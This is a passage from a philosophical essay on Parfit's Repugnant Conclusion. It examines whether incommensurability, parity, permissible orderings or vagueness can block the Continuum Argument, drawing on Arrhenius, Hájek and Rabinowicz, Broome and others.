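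Fanciullo makes a similar objection with shorter lives. Suppose that at each step we shorten the lives a little, keep their quality the same, and add enough people to increase the total amount of excellent life. He argues that these comparisons are precise because only durations and numbers change. Setting fairness aside, thirty seconds of pain are equally bad whether one person suffers them all or three people suffer ten seconds each. So Parfit's view implies that a world with enough people who each live for one ecstatic minute would be better than A.

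We can then add a hundred drab years to each of these lives and spread the minute of ecstasy through them. Nobody loses anything, and everyone gains years worth living. So this world is better still, and by transitivity better than A. Fanciullo calls this result the Slightly Less Repugnant Conclusion, and thinks the extra minute will hardly comfort people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

He considers the objection that the added years change the quality of life and so make the comparison imprecise. He answers that imprecision requires a trade-off. Being an investment banker may be imprecisely as good as being a writer, but a banker who also gets some mildly rewarding writing to do is simply better off. Judging the lives worse because the drab years lower their average quality would imply that adding a little torture to a life could be better than adding a great deal of drabness.

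The shortening of the lives is easier to question. Fanciullo imagines each person living through one minute of a life in A, with the memories that go with it. This may preserve the quality of an ecstatic experience, but Parfit's best things also include friendships and creative work, which take time. Someone who only remembers a friendship that never happened has not had one. If these goods disappear as lives get shorter, quality does change. The objection is therefore strongest if the best things in life are experiences. Even then, Parfit might have accepted the result, since in 1986 he had described a similar world as less repugnant, though still hard to prefer.

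### Raising, adding and equalising

The simple Continuum Argument assumes premise (A) without arguing for it. Parfit also considered arguments that support the move to a larger and poorer world in two stages. One starts with N people at level 100. We first raise them to 200 and add a million times as many people at level 1, and then we bring everyone to level 2. Parfit accepted the first change but denied that the second was an improvement, because it would destroy all the best things in life. At level 2 there would be no art or science, and no deep love or friendship.

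He found it much harder to answer an argument with smaller changes:

| World | Quality of life | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | N people at 100 | 100N |
| Raised A Plus | N people at 101 and 1,000,000N at 95 | 95,000,101N |
| B | 1,000,001N people at 99 | 99,000,099N |

Raised A Plus seems better than A, because the best-off people have better lives and everyone else has a life nearly as good. B seems better than Raised A Plus, because the same number of people have more well-being in total and share it equally. So B is better than A. If we repeat these changes at lower and lower levels, we reach the Repugnant Conclusion.

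Parfit thought that we could not defensibly deny that Raised A Plus is better than A. So he denied that B is better than Raised A Plus, and claimed instead that

(K) because the values conflict, B and Raised A Plus are imprecisely equally good.

B is better in utilitarian and egalitarian terms, but the best things in people's lives are worse there. Parfit admitted that (K) is not plausible in itself, since the best lives fall only from level 101 to 99. He defended it with the same test as before, arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion is much harder to believe.

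Arrhenius doubts that the values conflict. The best things get slightly worse for N people, but they may get better for a million times as many, which would explain why those people rise from 95 to 99. Alternatively, everyone might have the same good things in both worlds, and B might only spread the pains more evenly. In either case, we don't have to choose between the best things in life and something else. Parfit could still say that the highest quality reached matters in a special way, but that would bring him close to the elitism he rejected.

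Arrhenius and Stefánsson state the argument more generally. Their target is a development of Parfit's reply by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that each world in the simple sequence is "almost better" than the one before. The argument has two premises besides transitivity:

- *Dominance Addition:* raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living makes a population better.
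- *Inequality Aversion:* take any high, middle and low level of welfare. For any number of people at the high level, there is some larger number at the low level such that it would be better if all of them were at the middle level.

Inequality Aversion is weaker than its name suggests. It is compatible with the view that it would take a hundred people rising from zero to ten to make up for one person's fall from twenty to ten.

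### Denying that the addition is an improvement

One way to resist the argument is to deny Dominance Addition because the added people make the world unequal. Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that this is hard to reconcile with the Pareto principle. They use a weak form of the principle, on which one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second.

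Suppose that a thousand people live at level 50. In an unequal alternative, a thousand people live at level 60 and another thousand at level 90. In an equal alternative, two thousand people live at level 55. The equal alternative is surely at least as good as the original world, since everyone is better off and there is no inequality. The unequal alternative is better than the equal one by the Pareto principle, so it must also be better than the original world. Anyone who says that inequality prevents this must reject the Pareto principle.

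In this example, though, the unequal world adds people who are better off than the rest, whereas the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion adds people who are worse off. Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider a reply based on this difference. Perhaps we may prefer the original world in the sequence because everyone there has a fantastic life, which is no longer true once we add worse lives. That reason does not apply to the thousand people at level 50, so it does not conflict with the Pareto principle.

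They find it odd to allow this preference while forbidding a preference based on equality. Equality is a widely recognised value, but no traditional view about distribution gives special importance to everyone having a fantastic life. This is less of a problem for someone who already thinks that the quality of the best lives has special importance. But there is a further difficulty, whatever our reason for rejecting Dominance Addition.

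Suppose we make everyone in A much better off and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If we add enough of them, Inequality Aversion implies that some world Z, where everyone has a life barely worth living, would be better than this mixed world. If A is better than Z, it must also be better than the mixed world. So to keep the belief that A is better than Z, we would have to say that making everyone in A much better off and adding lives worth living makes the world *worse*, not just that A and the mixed world are incommensurable.

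### Denying that equality is an improvement

Parfit accepted the addition, so he had to reject Inequality Aversion. But Inequality Aversion follows from a principle that is even harder to reject, which Arrhenius calls Non-Elitism. It says roughly that a slight loss for one of the best-off people can be outweighed by gains at least as large for some number of the worst-off people, if the loser and the gainers all end up at the same level. This has to hold whatever the lives of the unaffected people are like, as long as they are within the range between the best-off and the worst-off.

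Using Parfit's own numbers, we can start with Raised A Plus, lower one person from 101 to 99, and raise a million people from 95 to 99. If we do this N times, we reach B. If every change is an improvement, B is better than Raised A Plus and (K) is false. So (K) implies that at least one change is not an improvement, even though in each change one person loses two levels and a million people gain four levels each. The argument works equally well with a billion people instead of a million. To block every version of it, Parfit has to say that no number of people gaining this much would guarantee an improvement.

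This is a much more surprising claim than the denial of premise (A). Many people doubt that creating extra people can make up for a loss of quality, but here the number of people stays the same. Arrhenius and Stefánsson think the idea of "almost better" does not help either, since it would mean that great gains for any number of the worst-off could almost, but never fully, make up for a slight loss to one of the best-off.

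Arrhenius grants, for the sake of argument, that one person's slight loss might be imprecisely comparable with one other person's similar gain. But he says this imprecision should eventually disappear as more people gain. He borrows Broome's word "greedy" for incomparability that spreads far beyond the cases where it seemed plausible.

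## What kind of incommensurability the reply needs

Parfit's reply fails if adding enough people would make each larger world better than the world before it. We could then enlarge the worlds in the sequence and run the Continuum Argument again. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) therefore point out in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* that the incommensurability must be persistent at some of the steps, meaning that it remains however many people we add to the larger, poorer world.

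Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, found the same problem in a series of pains. Each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, and so seems worse, yet the last pain seems less bad than the first. Someone can consistently reply that some neighbouring pains are incommensurable, or that it is indeterminate which is worse. But if the first pain is so bad that no length of the last could be as bad, the incommensurability has to be radical, meaning that at some steps, prolonging the milder pain never makes it worse than its neighbour. Handfield and Rabinowicz consider this a significant drawback that defenders of the reply had not acknowledged. They think a reply based on indeterminacy has a similar drawback.

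One step of this kind is not enough for Z to be worse than A, a result that Hájek and Rabinowicz credit to Toby Handfield. Suppose that K and L are incommensurable and that every step except the one from K to L is an improvement. Then K is better than A (or is A itself), and Z is better than L (or is L itself). If A is better than Z, transitivity implies that K is better than L, which contradicts the assumption that they are incommensurable. With two such steps, this contradiction does not arise. One step would be enough for someone who claims only that Z is not better than A.

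Parfit claimed much more, since (D) makes every step incommensurable. Hájek and Rabinowicz find this too radical, because it would mean that if everyone with an excellent life lost one second of pleasure, millions of extra excellent lives could not make up for it. They think some of the steps can be improvements.

### Parity and permissible preferences

Incommensurability does not usually persist however much one option is improved. In Thornley's example of the two jobs, a high enough salary makes the job with longer hours better, presumably because there is a limit to how much anyone may reasonably value the extra free time.

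Rabinowicz (2022), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, defends Parfit's reply by explaining how persistence could arise. He grants that persistence is "highly atypical", but thinks we can make sense of it if we analyse value in terms of fitting attitudes. On this analysis, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. "Permissible" here means only that the preference is not unfitting, rather than that it is legally or morally permitted.

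Parity can be persistent if some permissible preferences rank a given number of better lives above any number of worse ones. Suppose it is permissible for you to prefer ten billion people at one level to any number at the next level down, and for me to prefer a large enough number at the lower level. Adding people will never make the larger world better, because you will never be required to prefer it. It won't make the larger world worse either, because I may still prefer it.

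### A model with 61 permissible orderings

Hájek and Rabinowicz represent these preferences with a set of permissible orderings. One world is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering, and two worlds are incommensurable if some permissible orderings rank one higher and some rank the other higher. "Better than" is transitive because each of these orderings is transitive.

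In their example, many people spend their lives listening to Bach, more people listen to Strauss, still more to Kenny G, and a huge number to the local army band. Everyone agrees that a life of muzak is drab, and that no number of drab lives makes up for the loss of real music. But people may draw the line between music and muzak in different places. Someone who draws it between Strauss and Kenny G will accept the changes from Bach to Strauss and from Kenny G to the army band, but not the change from Strauss to Kenny G.

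We can do the same with the numbered levels. Suppose there are 61 permissible orderings, one for each whole number k from 20 to 80. In each ordering, lives at level k or above are strongly superior to lives below k, so even one life at level k ranks above any number of lives below k. If two populations are on the same side of k, the one with the greater total well-being ranks higher.

In the step from level 50 to level 49, the world at level 49 has ten times as many people. In 60 of the orderings, both levels are on the same side of k, so the larger world ranks higher. It ranks lower only in the ordering where k is 50, and adding more people to it can't change that. The two worlds are therefore persistently incommensurable.

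There are 99 steps from level 100 to level 1. The first 20 and the last 18 are improvements in every ordering, and each of the other 61 is an improvement in every ordering but one. The exception is a different ordering each time, so the comparison with A, the starting world of ten billion people at level 100, changes gradually:

| Level of the later world | Orderings that rank it above A | Orderings that rank it below A | Result |
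|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61 | 0 | Better than A |
| 79 | 60 | 1 | Incommensurable with A |
| 50 | 31 | 30 | Incommensurable with A |
| 20 | 1 | 60 | Incommensurable with A |
| 19 | 0 | 61 | Worse than A |
| 1 | 0 | 61 | Worse than A |

### "Almost better"

Hájek and Rabinowicz call one thing almost better than another if it ranks higher in nearly all, but not all, permissible orderings. The world at level 49 is almost better than the world at level 50, since it ranks higher in 60 orderings out of 61. "Almost better" is not transitive, because every world in the sequence is better or almost better than the one before, yet the last is worse than the first.

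Majority voting can go wrong in the same way, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worst, in the orders 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2. Then a majority prefers option 3 to option 2, a majority prefers option 2 to option 1, and a majority prefers option 1 to option 3.

There is a limit to how close to "better" all the steps can be. If A is better than Z, every permissible ordering must contain at least one step that is not an improvement, because otherwise transitivity would put Z above A. So if we find, for each step, the share of orderings in which it is not an improvement, these shares must add up to at least 1. With 99 steps, the average share is at least 1/99. Smaller steps can make the shares as small as we like, but the shares can't all be zero. Hájek and Rabinowicz note the same limit for infinite sets of orderings,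 where a set of exceptions can have zero weight without being empty. If the exceptions at every step have zero weight, "almost better" becomes transitive and the paradox returns.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also use "almost better" to explain why the steps are so convincing. When people compare incommensurable things, such as the genius of Einstein and Bach, they usually feel no pull either way or feel pulled both ways, and different people give different answers. But in the Continuum Argument, people tend to agree at every step that the larger world is better. Parfit did not explain why they would all make this mistake. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that "almost better" is so close to "better" that we overlook or ignore the few reasonable ways of weighing quality and numbers that would favour the smaller world. If we replace Bach with Chopin, then Schumann, and finally Salieri, it gets easier to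 say that Einstein was the greater genius. They think the steps of the Continuum Argument are near the easy end of such a scale.

This is a better explanation than Parfit's comparison with the climate, because it allows someone to see both the loss and the gain clearly and still be slightly wrong. But the evidence for it is weak. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that readers who attend closely to a step may notice a slight hesitation, and many may notice none. They also give some orderings more weight than others, and choose the weights to fit the judgments we already make. The model therefore shows that these judgments are nearly right if A is better than Z, but it gives no separate reason to think A is better.

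### Where the sharp breaks go

Each of the 61 orderings still has a sharp break. In the ordering where k is 50, one person at level 50 ranks above any number of people at level 49. Any complete and transitive ordering that ranks Z below A must have such a break somewhere, as the lexical views discussed earlier do. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that incomplete orderings could leave some pairs of worlds unranked. But we would want to know why, and the natural explanation is that the person ranking the worlds is undecided between several complete orderings, each of which would have a sharp break.

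I think this is a limited improvement on a sharp break in value itself. We no longer have to say that one life at level 50 is better than any number at level 49, only that someone may reasonably prefer it. But Thornley's example makes even this hard to accept. If neighbouring lives differ by one second of pain, this view implies that it is sometimes permissible to prefer a single life to any number of lives with one more second of pain.

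The model also has to exclude some preferences that seem reasonable. Someone who always prefers the greater total accepts every step and prefers Z to A. If we add her ordering to the other 61, A still ranks above Z in 61 of the 62 orderings, but A is no longer better than Z. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that Z would then be almost worse than A, which is enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But Parfit thought that A was better, and on this model he can say so only if nobody may reasonably rank worlds by their totals.

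We might justify the breaks by supposing that something important disappears there. In an example from Hájek and Rabinowicz, people's connections with others gradually weaken until they can no longer flourish. People may reasonably disagree about where this happens, even if they agree that it happens somewhere. But anyone who places the loss at a particular step will not think the loss of quality there is slight. The reply is therefore similar to Thomas and Carlson's denial of small steps, except that it does not require everyone to find the large loss in the same place.

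The complete orderings create another difficulty for Parfit. He could stop at weak superiority, despite Cato's proof, because he did not accept completeness. But here every permissible ordering is complete, so the proof applies to each one. Suppose that every ordering satisfies Independence and ranks ten billion excellent lives above any number of drab lives. Then every ordering also ranks a single excellent life above any number of drab lives, so one excellent life is better than any number of drab ones. In the illustrative model, one person at level 80 is better than any number of people at level 19.

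To avoid this, some orderings would have to violate Independence, for example by giving added lives less value as their number grows. Rabinowicz concludes that Parfit should give up the Simple View about the value of added lives, because keeping it has implausible implications. That would be a loss for Parfit, who turned to lexical superiority partly because it seemed to let him keep the Simple View.

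### Is the incommensurability idle?

Broome argues that incommensurability contributes nothing to refuting the Repugnant Conclusion. He starts with a different way to repair the sequence. If a larger world is only almost better than its neighbour, we could raise its members' well-being instead of adding more people. This repair fails in the 61-ordering model, because a world at level 49 becomes better than the world at level 50 only if we raise it to level 50 or above, and then the level has not fallen. Any sequence from level 100 to level 1 must fall below every k at some point.

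Broome accepts that persistent incommensurability would block both repairs, but he thinks the shape of the better boundary explains why the incommensurability persists. In the model, A's better boundary falls from level 100 until it reaches level 80 at 12.5 billion people, then stays flat. No world below level 80 is better than A, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false, whether the worlds below the boundary are worse than A or incommensurable with it.

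We can check this by keeping only the ordering where k is 80 and removing the other 60. All comparisons are then precise, but exactly the same worlds are better than A as before. So Broome is right that incommensurability is not needed to make the Repugnant Conclusion false.

Allowing more than one ordering changes how worlds below the boundary compare with those above it. If 80 is the only permissible k, a trillion people at level 79 are worse than one person at level 80. With all 61 orderings, the trillion are almost better. So Parfit can avoid saying that a slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. Broome replies that there is no discomfort in saying this, because the steps of the argument should already have lost their appeal.

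A precise ordering can also make the break less drastic. In the earlier ordering by w × n/(n + 1), a trillion people at level 90 are only slightly worse than 91 people at level 91. That ordering violates Independence, though orderings with a fixed threshold can satisfy it. So the choice between "almost better" and "slightly worse" depends partly on whether we would rather give up Independence or allow people to prefer one life to any number of slightly worse ones.

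### Chang's parity and the case for vagueness

Chang also thinks that parity stops the Continuum Argument, but she treats it as a fourth basic way two things can compare, besides one being better, worse, or equally good, rather than defining it by permissible preferences. She argues that Parfit rejected measuring every difference in value on a scale of units, but still seemed to assume that these three relations were the only ones. If neighbouring worlds are on a par instead, the chain of improvements breaks. But this doesn't solve the repair problem unless we can also explain why adding people never makes the larger world better.

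Chang's Chaining Argument for parity itself proceeds by small steps. Applied to Parfit's example, its premises are that we can compare Einstein with a very bad composer, and that a slight improvement in the composer could not make the two incomparable. If we keep improving the composer until he is as good as Bach, it follows that we can compare Einstein with Bach. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that if the key predicate is vague, this is most plausibly a sorites argument, like the argument that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else. If the predicate is precise, he thinks the argument either begs the question or has no force against Chang's opponents.

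Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, thinks the Continuum Argument may have the same fault. Parfit had denied this, because each step in a sorites argument is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in his is supposed to be an improvement. Thomas answers by inventing a relation on which one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Suppose we start with an ecstatic pleasure, and at each step make it slightly less intense and twice as long. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, and "outdoes" is transitive, so a barely noticeable pleasure should outdo the ecstatic one. It can't, because it is not ecstatic. The steps seem right only because we think a slight drop in intensity cannot stop an ecstatic pleasure from being ecstatic. This is a sorites argument about "ecstatic", even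 though each step is supposed to make a difference.

The 61 orderings can also represent vagueness. On one standard theory of vagueness, a claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making our words precise. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that we could treat each ordering as one way of making "better" precise. It would then be almost determinate that the world at level 49 is better than the world at level 50, and fully determinate that Z is worse than A. They prefer parity because they think people may reasonably weigh quality and numbers differently, but they do not claim to have refuted the vagueness interpretation. Parity and vagueness can also be combined, since it may be vague which orderings are permissible.

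The two readings differ on whether there is a sharp break. If the orderings represent vagueness, it is true that at some level one life is better than any number of lives just below it, but it is indeterminate which level this is. If they represent permissible preferences, there is no such level, because no break appears at the same level in all 61 orderings. So the vagueness reading keeps the claim that Thornley found hard to believe.

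Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, accepts that a version of the Continuum Argument may have the same structure as some sorites arguments, but denies that we can respond to both in the same way. He draws on Parfit's view that some facts just consist in others. For example, the fact that something is a country consists in facts about its members, territory, culture and government. If we know all those facts about a borderline case, it may hardly matter whether we call it a country, so we can accept an indeterminate boundary without much worry. It is harder to accept that it could be indeterminate whether a trillion lives are better than one.

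Broome doubts that the sorites form is good evidence of vagueness. In a row of coins, each might be heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect. If one coin is above the average weight, it seems that the next must be too, yet the last coin is not. "Above the average weight" is nevertheless precise, so the row has a sharp cut-off, even though we cannot find it.
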